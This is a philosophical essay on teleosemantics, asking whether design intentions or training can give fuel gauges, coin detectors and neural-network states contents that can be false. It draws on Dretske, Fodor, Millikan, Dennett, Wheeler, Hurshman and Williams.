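# Can design or training give an artificial system states that misrepresent?

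## What does it take for a state inside a machine to be wrong?

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Sentences, maps and perceptions are representations, and researchers often describe the internal states of artificial systems as representations too. They say, for example, that one pattern of activity in a neural network stands for a dog in a picture and another for the tone of a film review. The content of a representation is the condition under which it is accurate. A state with content misrepresents when that condition is not met.

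Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which functions wholly or partly determine what a state represents. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, dates it to the mid-1980s and the work of the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. They were thinking mainly of living things and relied on biological functions. Machines did not evolve, so any functions their states have must come from somewhere else. The likely sources are the people who build and use the machines and the training that shaped the states.

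### A fuel gauge

A car's fuel gauge is about the simplest machine whose state could be called wrong. A float rides on the petrol and turns an arm, whose position sets the current that moves the needle. Fred Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, counted such instruments as representational systems, by which he meant any system that has the function of indicating, through its various states, the condition of something else. He distinguished what a system represents, which he called the topic, from how the system represents it, which he called the comment. The gauge's topic is the amount of petrol in the tank, and its comment might be that there is almost none. Someone who takes a bush for a crouching animal and runs has the bush as topic and a mistaken comment on it. A gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty likewise has a mistaken comment on the amount of petrol.

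"The gauge is wrong" can mean several things, though. A part may be broken, such as a leaking float or a corroded contact. An output may be bad, in the sense that it leads to something nobody wants. Or the needle's position may be false. These faults don't always occur together. If the needle jams at "full" just as the owner fills the tank, a part is broken but the reading is true, at least for the first few miles. If a car in good working order is parked on a steep slope, the petrol may run to one end of the tank and lift the float, which gives a false reading with nothing broken. A car that cuts its engine on a motorway because the needle has correctly reached "empty" produces a bad output from a true state. A false "empty" may also have a good result, if it sends the driver to a garage where a mechanic notices a worn tyre.

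Only the false state is a misrepresentation. It is also the hardest of these to explain, because we have to say how the needle, which is a strip of metal at an angle, can have content.

### Why correlation cannot yield error

Correlation alone does not explain how a petrol gauge can be wrong. A full tank reliably puts the needle at "full", so the needle carries information about the tank, and perhaps meaning is nothing more than carrying information. Dretske developed this idea in a 1981 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a later version, in which a state R indicates a condition C if and only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one, provided certain background conditions hold. Under this definition, a state cannot indicate something false. Looser definitions allow exceptions, but they do not make those exceptions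 errors. As Jerry Fodor observed in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), correlations can be more or less reliable, but there is no such thing as a "miscorrelation".

Fodor's argument is now known as the disjunction problem. Here it is with the gauge in place of his letters. Full tanks put the needle at "full". So, once in a while, does a short circuit. One would like to hold that the needle means *full tank* and that the readings due to short circuits are false. But the needle's position correlates only imperfectly with full tanks. If nothing else ever moves it there, then

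P(full tank | needle at "full") < 1, while
P(full tank or short circuit | needle at "full") = 1.

If a state means whatever it correlates with best, the needle's position therefore means *full tank or short circuit*, which is true when a short circuit moves the needle. If the steep slope is also included, the content becomes *full tank, short circuit or steep slope*. Every cause that might have made the reading false is added to the content in this way, so the reading is still true.

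Dretske's own example of a doorbell works the same way. Feser (2010) explains in a blog post on Dretske that when a fault makes the bell ring, the ringing naturally means that current is flowing in the circuit, and current is flowing. Anyone who takes the ringing as a mistaken report of a visitor is relying on what people use doorbells for.

Dretske's 1981 solution distinguishes the period in which a subject learns a representation from the period afterwards. During learning, a teacher makes sure that the state occurs only in the presence of the right thing, and this correlation fixes the content. If something else sets the state off later, the state is false. Fodor thought the proposal ingenious but hopeless. He argued that no principled line separates learning from later use, and that the proposal leaves innate states with no way to be false. His main objection was that the wrong things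 could also have set the state off during learning, had they been present. Suppose that Joan learns her concept of a cat from cats alone, and years later applies it to a small fox. If a fox sets off the state now, one would presumably have done so during her lessons too. Once such possibilities are counted, the lessons linked the state to cats or small foxes.

One reply is that the teacher would have corrected the fox response. Fodor granted that this reply picks out cats. But it relies on the teacher's intention to reward only responses to cats, and the theory was meant to explain meaning without appealing to anyone's intentions. The exchange bears fairly directly on machines, because a network in training has a teacher of sorts, a program that scores its outputs.

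Another repair restricts the correlation to normal conditions. A voltmeter's reading tracks the voltage as long as the terminals are clean, so a zero reading means *no voltage*, not *no voltage or corroded terminals*. This seems right. Fodor asked how anyone knows which factor the reading is about and which is merely a normal condition, and answered that we know what voltmeters are for. He compared a coin in a pocket, whose diameter varies with air temperature if body temperature is held fixed, and with body temperature if air temperature is held fixed. We have no reason to think the coin misrepresents the air temperature when its owner has a fever, since the coin is not for measuring either temperature. By appealing to a purpose, Fodor could distinguish a correct reading from a wrong one, and both from something that merely looks like a reading, but he could find no other way to do so.

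### Functions, and which of them allow malfunction

If the needle has the function of indicating petrol, it is supposed to indicate petrol and can fail to do so. This allows for error, which correlation alone did not. Short circuits still move the needle, but responding to them is not its function, so they are not part of what it represents. Dretske himself made this appeal to function in a 1986 paper.

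Defenders of teleosemantics insist that "supposed to" describes a fact rather than giving an instruction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an item's having a function implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. The theory needs only a notion of function that lets an item have a function and fail to perform it. Philosophers have offered several notions of function, which differ in whether they allow such failure.

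A **selected-effect function** is what an item did in the past that explains why selection kept it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is the function. Some versions count only recent selection, so on those versions a penguin's flippers, which descend from wings, no longer have the function of flight. Because the function depends on what earlier hearts did, a heart that stops beating still has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguish failing to do something from having lost the ability to do it, and an item keeps its selected-effect function in both cases. For example, a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

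A **causal-role function** is what an item contributes to a capacity of the system it is part of, whatever the item's history. Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* responds to Carl Hempel, who had looked for a way to make functional statements explain why vertebrates have heartbeats in the first place. Cummins's approach breaks a complex activity down into the activities of the parts, much as an engineer does with an unfamiliar circuit board. The approach has trouble with malfunction. If an item's function is among the things it is disposed to do, it cannot have the function without the disposition, so a corroded fuel gauge that no longer tracks the petrol level no longer has the function of tracking it and cannot be malfunctioning. Some defenders reply that a malfunctioning part is one that behaves atypically for its kind, and others that biology can do without the notion of malfunction.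 The first reply seems to me to get too many cases wrong. If a factory fits a whole series of cars with leaky floats, bad gauges become typical and so would not count as malfunctioning.

 Put more plainly, the reply gives the wrong verdict in such a case, since it would count the leaky floats as sound.

A **design function** is a purpose that an artefact or its part has because its maker intended it. Design functions easily account for malfunction, because a device can fail to do what its maker intended. But intentions themselves have content, so design functions cannot explain how content first arises. At most they give a device derived content, which depends on someone else's thoughts or conventions, rather than original content, which does not.

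Larry Wright tried in the 1970s to cover organisms and artefacts with one formula. On his account, the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes problems with both clauses. The first seems to rule out malfunction. The second is too permissive. If a man grips a live pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip acquires the function of letting current run through him. Most successors dropped the first clause and replaced the loose "because" in the second with a requirement that X was selected for doing Z. This need not be natural selection. Papineau appealed to learning, Dretske to conditioning, and Justin Garson has argued that keeping some items and losing others is enough, even where nothing makes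 copies of itself. Whether training a network also counts as selection of this kind is a separate question.

### The frog's fly detector

Frogs snap at small, dark things that move past. These things set off a brain state that triggers the snap, and ancestral frogs with this arrangement ate better than frogs without it. According to teleosemantics, this history gives the state a content. Roughly, the state represents whatever it has the function of responding to, or whatever has to be there for the response to serve its function. If a healthy frog snaps at a dark pellet of dirt flicked past it, has its brain state misrepresented anything?

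Millikan and Papineau explain what a state represents by looking at the mechanism that uses it, which they call the consumer. As Papineau (2016) puts it in *Teleosemantics*, if a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. The frog's consumer is the machinery that aims and fires the tongue. Snapping at a pellet of dirt brings the frog no advantage, so the state is false when a pellet triggers it. Millikan takes the content to be *frog food*, because snapping helped ancestral frogs survive only when frog food was there. Papineau prefers *flying insect*. He argues that the specific job of the prey-catching system is to catch the insect, and that the tongue has not failed if the stomach then fails to digest it. He had earlier thought the content was indeterminate between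 such options.

On this view, a state's content does not depend on what usually causes it, so a state such as an alarm can be false most of the time and keep its content. Vervet monkeys give a particular call for eagles. Papineau supposes, without vouching for the zoology, that clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of these calls because the monkeys give them so readily. The call would still mean *eagle*, because looking up is useful only when there is an eagle, and missing one eagle is worse than looking up needlessly many times.

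Neander and Dretske derive a state's content from the mechanism that produces it. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Neander holds that it represents what the producing system has the function of responding to, and a system can only acquire such a function for something that affects it. An object's size, darkness and motion affect a frog's eye, but its nutritional value does not. So the content is *small, dark, moving thing*, which is true of the pellet. The frog gets no food, but its visual system has made no mistake. Frogs can still misrepresent on Neander's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions animals with damage to the thalamus that try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

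Theories of this kind have to explain why a state in the frog represents the moving thing rather than the light it reflects or the pattern on the retina, which are also causes of the state. Dretske worried about a similar problem in bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which pull them down towards oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby leads them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate an absence of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Neander's solution is to ask which response is the means to the other. The frog responds to the moving thing by responding to the light, and never the other way round, so the state represents the moving thing.

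Fodor objected that biology cannot settle what such a state represents. Where flies and small dark moving things always go together, a mechanism that catches one catches the other, and its function can be described either way. This is called the problem of indeterminacy, because the facts about function do not determine a single content. The usual reply is that selection works through causes, so a property counts only if it helped cause the selection. This rules out thumping as a function of the heart, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because being small and dark helped by setting off the snap, and being nutritious helped by feeding the frog.

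A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski challenges the consumer theory. His imaginary kimu acquire by mutation a state that red things trigger, and a liking for it that leads them up a hill every dawn to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. According to the consumer theory, the state means something like *no snorf here*, even though a kimu might never have met a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski finds this absurd. Papineau replies that the intuition assumes a general-purpose visual system, which would represent red because it served many ends, and that a creature whose state only steered it away from snorf would be a different case. I see no neutral way to settle the disagreement, but Papineau's reply does show that what the state means depends on what else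 in the creature uses it.

The gauge raises the same problem as the pellet. If someone fills the tank with water, the needle rises to "full". No part is broken, and the float has responded to liquid as it always does. The reading is true if its content is *this much liquid*, but false if its content is *this much fuel*. The frog's state could likewise mean *fly*, *frog food* or *small, dark, moving thing*, and each of these contents would make it false in different cases.

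### How training builds a network's states

Nobody chooses the internal states of a neural network the way a designer chooses the float in a fuel gauge. A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the stored weight of that connection, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, while weights change only during training. In what follows, "internal state" usually means a pattern of activations.

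The weights typically start out random. A training program gives the network an example, compares the output with a target and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

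new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

The program repeats this over many examples. Developers train large language models in stages. In pre-training, the target is the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a narrower task or on ratings of its answers.

### Two places to look for a function

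One possible source of a state's function is the purpose people have for the machine. If engineers build a network to detect tumours and a hospital uses it for that, perhaps the states inside it inherit functions from that purpose, as the float inherits one from the gauge. But the gauge's engineers picked the float and knew what it was for, whereas the network's engineers may not know that a given pattern of activations exists.

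Training history could also give a state a function. A pattern of activations may have helped lower the loss, and the weights that produce it may have their values partly for that reason. On this proposal, the pattern has a training function, which comes from its contribution to success during training, much as the frog's state has its function because it helped earlier frogs eat. The proposal works only if gradient descent resembles selection closely enough to confer functions. It also faces the same problem as the frog case, since a pattern may have responded to one thing during training but helped because of another.

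## Can a designer's intention make a device's state wrong?

The appeal to design functions is strongest for hand-built devices. Somebody chose the fuel gauge's float, arm and dial and knew what each was for. If a person's purpose can ever make a machine's state false, it should be able to do so in a device like this.

### Symbols, instruments and natural systems

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske sorted representational systems by where their functions come from, a division he summarises in *The Nature of Consciousness*. Symbols, such as the marks on a map or the elements of a code, cannot represent anything on their own. Instruments, such as gauges, contain signs that are causally connected to what they indicate. People give both symbols and instruments their functions, while natural systems have indicator functions of their own.

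Suppose that at dinner a driver explains a collision by using the salt cellar to represent her car and the pepper mill to represent a van. If she puts the salt cellar in the wrong place, the arrangement misrepresents the collision. But the salt cellar doesn't respond to the car. She places it according to what she believes, so a mistake in the arrangement starts as her mistake.

A gauge is different because its needle moves whether or not anyone has a belief about the petrol. People decide what the needle is for, but not what it can indicate. *Dretske's Compass*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, illustrates this with a compass, which indicates magnetic north. The compass doesn't indicate the habitat of polar bears, even though they live in the far north, and it won't lead anyone to the ones in a zoo, whatever anyone intends it to do.

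The notes discuss an argument that this selectivity already gives the compass original content. "Indicates magnetic north" can be true of the compass while "indicates the habitat of polar bears" is false of it, and talk about beliefs is selective in the same way. The notes raise the question of whether everything with this kind of selectivity has original content. Even if it does, selectivity alone leaves the compass in the same position as tree rings and smoke, which Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, contrasts with states that can misrepresent. The compass can be wrong about magnetic north only if somebody made it, or carries it, to find magnetic north, because that purpose sets a standard it can fail to meet.

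In natural systems nobody assigns the standard. The philosopher Stephen Stich explains how Dretske thought conditioning could produce one. At first, an internal state C indicates some condition F but does not cause a movement M. Through conditioning, C comes to cause M because it indicates F, and from then on indicating F is C's function. A fuel gauge has a partly similar history, since its float is connected to the needle because the float's height indicates the petrol level. But an engineer knew this and made the connection for that reason, so the gauge remains an instrument in Dretske's sense.

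### The wrong tyres

The speedometer is another of Dretske's instruments. A traditional one responds to how fast the axle turns, and whoever marks the dial converts turns into miles per hour by assuming a tyre of a certain size. On larger tyres the car travels further with each turn, so the reading is too low. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *I Changed My Tires; Was I Too Speedy?* gives the relation:

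actual speed = speedometer reading × (new tyre diameter ÷ original tyre diameter)

If a car designed for 60-centimetre tyres is fitted with 66-centimetre ones, it is doing 55 miles per hour when its speedometer reads 50. The speedometer is not broken, and its needle is where it has always been when the axle turns at that rate. The reading is false because the makers meant the needle to indicate the car's speed. If they had meant it to indicate how fast the axle turns, the same position would be accurate.

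As with Fodor's voltmeter, correlation alone would allow the needle to mean *50 on small tyres or 55 on large ones*, a reading that would be true in both cars. The designer's purpose rules it out.

The owner could correct the speedometer by relabelling the 50 mark on the dial as 55. The needle position that used to mean 50 miles per hour would then mean 55, even though the axle, cable and needle had not changed. The meaning of an instrument's state can therefore change without any change in the mechanism that produces it.

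### How a maker's intention gives a function

So far the designer's purpose has done a lot of work without any account of how a purpose gets from a person into a piece of metal. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers one. "Proper function" is her term for what an item is for, as opposed to what it happens to do. Roughly, an item A has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

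- **Copying.** A is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F partly because of the copied features, and A exists because they performed it.
- **Derivation.** A is the product of something that itself has the proper function of bringing F about, and that normally does so by producing an item like A.

An item that meets the derivation condition has a derived proper function. Unlike derived content, a derived proper function need not depend on anyone's thoughts. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a chameleon. The mechanism that changes its skin colour has the function of hiding chameleons from predators. In a particular chameleon at a particular place and time, the mechanism has the derived function of matching the background there, even if neither the chameleon nor anyone else intends the match.

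Artefacts are produced by intentions, and Millikan holds that intentions have proper functions too, which coincide with what the intentions are explicitly about. An intention to build something that shows the fuel level has the function of getting the fuel level shown. The first fuel gauge would have inherited that function although no earlier gauge had worked, and would have kept it even if the needle had stuck on the first day. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin's train brake, operated by a piece of string, which he called very good though it hadn't worked yet. She finds it funny that he calls it very good, but sees nothing wrong with calling it a brake. Likewise, a can opener built on an entirely new principle may resemble no earlier can opener and fail to open a single can, yet still be a can opener.

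A device can gain a further function once people copy it. If a factory keeps making a gauge because earlier ones showed drivers their fuel level, the later gauges meet the copying condition. Millikan's *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014) groups artefacts copied for their effects with inherited organs and behaviour learned by trial and error. A screwdriver can have one function from copying and another from its user. People keep making screwdrivers because they turn screws, and someone using one also gives it the function of driving a particular screw into a particular piece of wood.

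A copied device's function depends on why it was copied. Suppose a firm reproduces an old gauge because people like to hang it on the wall. The copies exist because earlier ones looked good, so their function is decoration, and a needle resting at "full" doesn't misrepresent how full any tank is.

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that accounts based on selection can't easily explain the function of a newly invented gadget, which plainly has one though nothing has yet selected it. Millikan's derivation condition covers that case, but it gives her definition two parts. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, thinks a two-part definition is worth avoiding, since evolved and intended functions seem to be functions in the same sense. Under his single-clause definition, an item has a function when the causal explanation of its origin places it under a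 norm to have a certain effect and so to contribute to its originators' "homestates". A homestate is a condition that a system tends to reach and adjusts itself to reach, as a homing pigeon does when the wind blows it off course.

A more awkward objection is that devices would get functions too easily if a designer's intention were enough. *Doing Things with Things* argues against the common view that an artefact has, at least initially, whatever function its designer intends. If someone nailed a horseshoe over the door to detect burglars and a burglar climbed in, it would be odd to say that the horseshoe misrepresented the house as empty. Millikan's condition may exclude this case, because nobody normally detects burglars by putting up horseshoes, though in the 1989 paper she leaves the exact meaning of "normal conditions" to an earlier book. Dropping intentions altogether would create a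 worse problem. The reading on a prototype gauge that nobody had yet copied could not count as too high, so engineers trying to correct it would have no error to look for.

### A coin detector goes to Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett devised a case in which a device's purpose changes but its mechanism stays the same. An American soft-drink machine contains a device built to accept US quarters and reject other objects. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state Dennett calls Q. Any disc of a certain weight, thickness, diameter and material will put it into Q, including quarters, some worthless slugs, and certain Panamanian coins called quarter-balboas. A coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines cannot distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock.

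While the machine is in the United States, Q is correct when a quarter causes it and false when a slug does. Q is also false when a Panamanian quarter-balboa causes it, because the makers meant the device to detect US quarters, even if they never thought about Panama. The device errs too if it rejects a legal quarter, because it should have entered Q. Dennett holds that only the shared intention of designers, builders, owners and users makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector. How often it errs doesn't change which kind of detector it is. An owner may tolerate some slugs because a better detector would cost more than the slugs do, but each slug the machine accepts is still a mistake.

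Now the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chooses the same device because it can recognise quarter-balboas, and installs it there. Dennett, citing Millikan, says that this choice gives the device a new function. The first quarter-balboa it accepts therefore produces a correct state, while US quarters now produce errors, as slugs still do. The device is internally the same as one the Panamanian government might have ordered specially.

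If the device reaches Panama by mistake or coincidence, Dennett holds that its first acceptance there means nothing. Once somebody sees that it is useful and starts using it, its later states mean what they would have meant if the franchise holder had chosen it from the start.

| Where the device is | What it is for, on Dennett's view | It accepts a US quarter | It accepts a quarter-balboa | It accepts a slug |
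|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | Detecting US quarters | Correct | Error | Error |
| In Panama by accident, before anyone adopts it | Nothing yet | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| In Panama, chosen for the job or later adopted | Detecting quarter-balboas | Error | Correct | Error |

The verdict on the accidental arrival is the least secure of these. The factory copied the device from earlier ones that were useful because they accepted US quarters, and shipping it to the wrong country does not change that history. Under Millikan's copying condition, it could still count as a detector of US quarters, and its first quarter-balboa would produce an error, just as it would have in Ohio. The same reasoning complicates the franchise holder's case, since a function that comes from copying needn't disappear when a new owner adds another. The device would then have functions from two sources,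 as the screwdriver does, but here the functions conflict. Its state on accepting a quarter-balboa would be false relative to the factory's purpose and true relative to the owner's.

Philosophers disagree about whose purpose determines what an artefact is for. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) reports Dennett's view that designers' intentions do not settle the question. Dennett mentions someone who buys an old-fashioned iron as a doorstop, and someone who anchors a boat with a mainframe computer. The paper contrasts this with Lynne Rudder Baker's view that malfunction in an artefact depends on the intentions of its designers or its users. The doorstop example suggests that both views have some merit. If the iron had a heating element that no longer worked, it would be broken as an iron but still work as a doorstop. Likewise, an artefact's state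 can be false only relative to some purpose. Drivers seldom notice this about the fuel gauge because they use it for the purpose its makers intended.

Content is also only as precise as the purpose behind it. When Dennett was writing, a quarter-balboa was officially worth exactly 25 US cents, so the owner of the Panamanian machine might lose nothing when it accepted a US quarter. The machine's state is false but harmless if the owner wants quarter-balboas, and it isn't false if the owner only wants coins worth 25 cents. An owner who has never considered the matter may have no purpose definite enough to settle whether the state is false.

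Dennett adds a coin counter to the device. It stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of American service, and he asks whether the device would keep its old function if someone forgot to reset the counter. He thinks it wouldn't, provided that the new owner chose the device for its new job. But the counter itself would be plainly wrong if the owner used it to count quarter-balboas, because it would show 1,435,793 after the first one.

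### Is derived content real content?

Dennett once offered Fodor a very simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a slug. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because the philosopher John Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, so Searle's charge is that the detector's content is merely derived.

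This seems correct as a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* compares thoughts with the percent sign and stop signs. The signs get their meanings from shared conventions, but people could think about percentages, or about how to cross a junction, before those conventions existed. The coin detector is like the signs, because its state came to mean something different in Panama as a result of what the people around it wanted.

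Dretske drew a stronger conclusion in 1985, arguing that if a symbol's meaning depends on our purposes, that meaning is irrelevant to what a machine does when it manipulates the symbol. The coin detector seems to support this. It dispenses a can for a slug just as it does for a quarter, and it would treat every coin in Panama exactly as it did at home, although its state has a different content there. A full explanation of why the can drops would include the disc's weight and diameter but could leave out what Q means. The meaning does help explain what people do. An engineer adjusts the detector because it has been mistaking slugs for quarters, and a driver looks for a garage because the needle indicates that the tank is nearly empty.

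Content that depends on people's intentions can still be real. A banknote has value only because people treat it as money, but a forged note still isn't as good as a real one. Once people have decided what the fuel gauge is for, whether its reading is true depends on how much petrol is in the tank, not on anyone's opinion of the reading, and a driver who trusts a false "full" will run out of petrol.

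The charge does establish that the needle is wrong by a standard its makers and users set, not by the machine's own, because the machine has none. Dennett accepts that the detector's content is derived and holds that human content is derived too, but one can say that a gauge misrepresents without accepting his claim about humans.

### The circularity charge

Circularity is a separate problem, and it would arise even if everyone agreed that derived content is perfectly real. The explanation of the gauge's content runs as follows:

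1. The needle's position means *the tank is full* because the needle has the function of indicating how much petrol there is.
2. It has that function because its designer intended it to indicate how much petrol there is.
3. The designer's intention is itself about the needle and the petrol, so it has content.

The content of the designer's intention also needs explaining. Appealing to another person's intention raises the same question about that intention, and appealing to the designer's own intention is circular. If something other than an intention explains the content, a theory of content should be based on that, and the designer's intention is only an intermediate step. Fodor's objection to relying on a teacher's intentions had the same form.

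In a passage included in course material from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske argues that a recipe for thought can't include anyone's attitudes, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. Nobody could learn from such a recipe how to make candy or what candy is. He compares the mistake to a boyhood attempt to make fudge by melting fudge in a frying pan. Using a second person's attitudes doesn't help, because that would be like making one person's candy out of another's.

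But Dretske also says that a recipe for cookies can list gumdrops. The cook doesn't need to know how to make them, so long as there are some. Explaining a gauge's content by its designer's intentions is permissible in the same way. The explanation starts from the fact that designers have intentions about petrol, and shows how these allow a strip of metal to represent petrol correctly or incorrectly. It becomes circular only when extended to all content, including the content of the designers' own thoughts. Content in general therefore can't be reduced to design, but this doesn't undermine the claim that gauges misrepresent.

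Millikan's own theory tries to avoid the circle by giving intentions proper functions, which come ultimately from a history of selection rather than from a further intention. The gauge's function then depends on the designer's intention, and the intention's content depends on what such states did in the past. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) disputes the last step. It grants that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful only because of those functions. It holds that an agent's intentions are purposeful in the sense that concerns immediate causes, and their neural basis in the sense that concerns evolutionary origins, so the intentions do not reduce to their neural basis.

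If that objection succeeds, Millikan loses part of her explanation of minds. The objection doesn't affect the fuel gauge's content, because its makers intended the needle to show the petrol level, whatever explains how they could intend that. But this content depends on the makers having had the instrument and its job in mind. That is easy to establish for a float and a dial, and much harder for a part that no designer specified.

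## Do designers' purposes reach parts that training built?

Suppose an email company builds a neural network to filter spam. Its engineers choose the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), the loss, and the training messages, each with a label recording whether someone marked it as spam. They don't choose what any unit in the middle of the network will do. Gradient descent sets the weights, and afterwards some pattern of activations that nobody planned, M, may turn out to be strong when a message asks for money.

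According to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, a machine learning model has too many weights for anyone to follow their adjustment directly, and inspecting the finished model does not easily reveal how it works. The chapter calls such models opaque, using Paul Humphreys's definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. By this definition a fuel gauge is opaque to most drivers, but the spam filter is more unusual because it is opaque to the people who built it.

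The engineers set a standard of correctness for some of the system's states. They decided that the last unit should give 1 for spam and 0 for anything else, and they chose a loss that measures how far its output is from the right number. If the unit gives 0.98 to a letter from the user's aunt, it is wrong by their standard, just as the gauge's needle can be. It is much less clear whether M can be wrong by a standard that comes from the engineers.

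### True and false outputs

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler argues that a language model's outputs are true or false because its designers built it to answer queries with true sentences. Some critics hold that the outputs are not really true or false, and that people only interpret them that way, as they might see a face in a cliff. Wheeler compares the model to his thermostat, whose display gives the temperature as 70.3 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat has no intentions, but its designers meant the display to state truths, and it does when it works. On his view, an accidental duplicate of a language model, which nobody had designed or trained on human writing, would not be providing truths.

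Wheeler also argues against Steffen Koch, who thinks that a model's names refer because it picked them up from people who used them to refer. Someone who has merely heard of Cicero can refer to him in this way. Wheeler replies that training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. If he counted the occurrences of "and" in his philosophy books, the count would be the same whether or not Kant meant anything by his sentences. Part of Wheeler's evidence about training is what ChatGPT told him, which is weak evidence, and he concedes that it would be crazy to credit the program with introspection. His claim about design doesn't depend on that evidence, and it is plausible for a chatbot that a company sells as a source of answers. It is less plausible for a model that has only been pre-trained, because pre-training targets the next word fragment whether or not the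 text is true.

The designers need not have any particular sentence in mind. Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank is thinking of either. The general intentions of the bank's staff and its programmers are enough to determine which one. Likewise, a chatbot's designers know that it will produce English sentences, which already have meanings, and they can intend its factual answers to be true without foreseeing any of them.

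M has no such public meaning, and the truth of an output doesn't show whether the states behind it were accurate. Suppose a printer estimates its remaining ink by counting pages. If the owner prints 500 nearly blank pages, the count is right but the message "ink low" is false. If the counter skips some pages while the owner prints dense photographs, the count is wrong but the message may still be true. Similarly, when a chatbot wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, an earlier state may have stood for Canberra before a later step went wrong, or that state may already have been mistaken. We can't tell which happened without first knowing the content of the earlier state, and Wheeler's argument establishes content only for the answer.

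### Hurshman's argument

The philosopher Clint Hurshman, in a 2024 paper called "Do opaque algorithms have functions?", argues that engineers' intentions do not give functions to the components of opaque networks. Iwan Williams, in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, reports this conclusion and replies to it. (An etiological function is one that comes from an item's history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meaning.) Williams's reply is the abstract of a talk that ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, scheduled for 2 July. The argument he reports has roughly this form:

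1. A component gets a function from its makers' intentions only if the makers have certain beliefs about how the component works.
2. The engineers of an opaque network lack those beliefs about its components.
3. So the components do not get functions from the engineers' intentions.

The first premise has some appeal, since a person can hardly intend a rivet to hold a wing on without knowing that there is a rivet. But the spam filter's engineers believe that whatever patterns form inside the network will help to sort the mail, and if that general belief were enough, M could get a function from them. Hurshman's conclusion therefore depends on the stronger premise that the makers must have beliefs about the specific component and what it does.

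Even then, the filter as a whole could be for blocking spam, and M could have a function from some other source, such as training. The engineers may also learn about M later. Suppose a researcher discovers it and the engineers connect it to a banner warning the reader that a message asks for money. They now have M and its job in mind, just as the gauge's designer had the float in mind, and a banner on a message that doesn't ask for money would be a plain mistake. The demanding premise only excludes components that nobody has found an individual use for, though in a large network that may be nearly all of them.

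### Deployment functions

Williams denies that engineers need any beliefs about a component for it to have a function. On his account, a whole system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it to predict the next word. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

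The filter is for blocking spam because people built it and use it for that. If M helps to block spam by carrying information about requests for money, then carrying that information is its function, and M represents that a message asks for money. The engineers' intention is about the filter as a whole, and M's function follows from that purpose and from how the filter works. Millikan's derived proper functions also allow an item to have a function that nobody has thought of. But she relies on the history of whatever produced the item, while Williams says that component functions are independent of any facts about training.

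Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures resistant to fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming them, because that is how they contributed to what the concrete was for.

The example is persuasive, but some of its appeal may come from the recipe's history. If Roman builders kept to a recipe because earlier concrete made from it had lasted, then the minerals helped the recipe survive, and forming the plates could be their selected-effect function. The first batch anyone ever mixed has no such history, so it shows what intention does alone. Its maker wants it to withstand the sea but has guessed at the ingredients. It is less obvious that the minerals in this batch are *supposed* to form plates, and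 one might say instead that the builder was lucky.

Williams sets three requirements for an account of functions meant to explain representation in AI systems. It should be normative, so that a component can malfunction rather than merely do something different. It should allow misrepresentation, and it should be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain when they say a network represents something. He thinks training functions and deployment functions both meet the first two requirements, but the third favours deployment functions. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of networks do, want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve us better. On his view, they are asking how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from the role training gave it.

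### Can a component fail at what it actually does?

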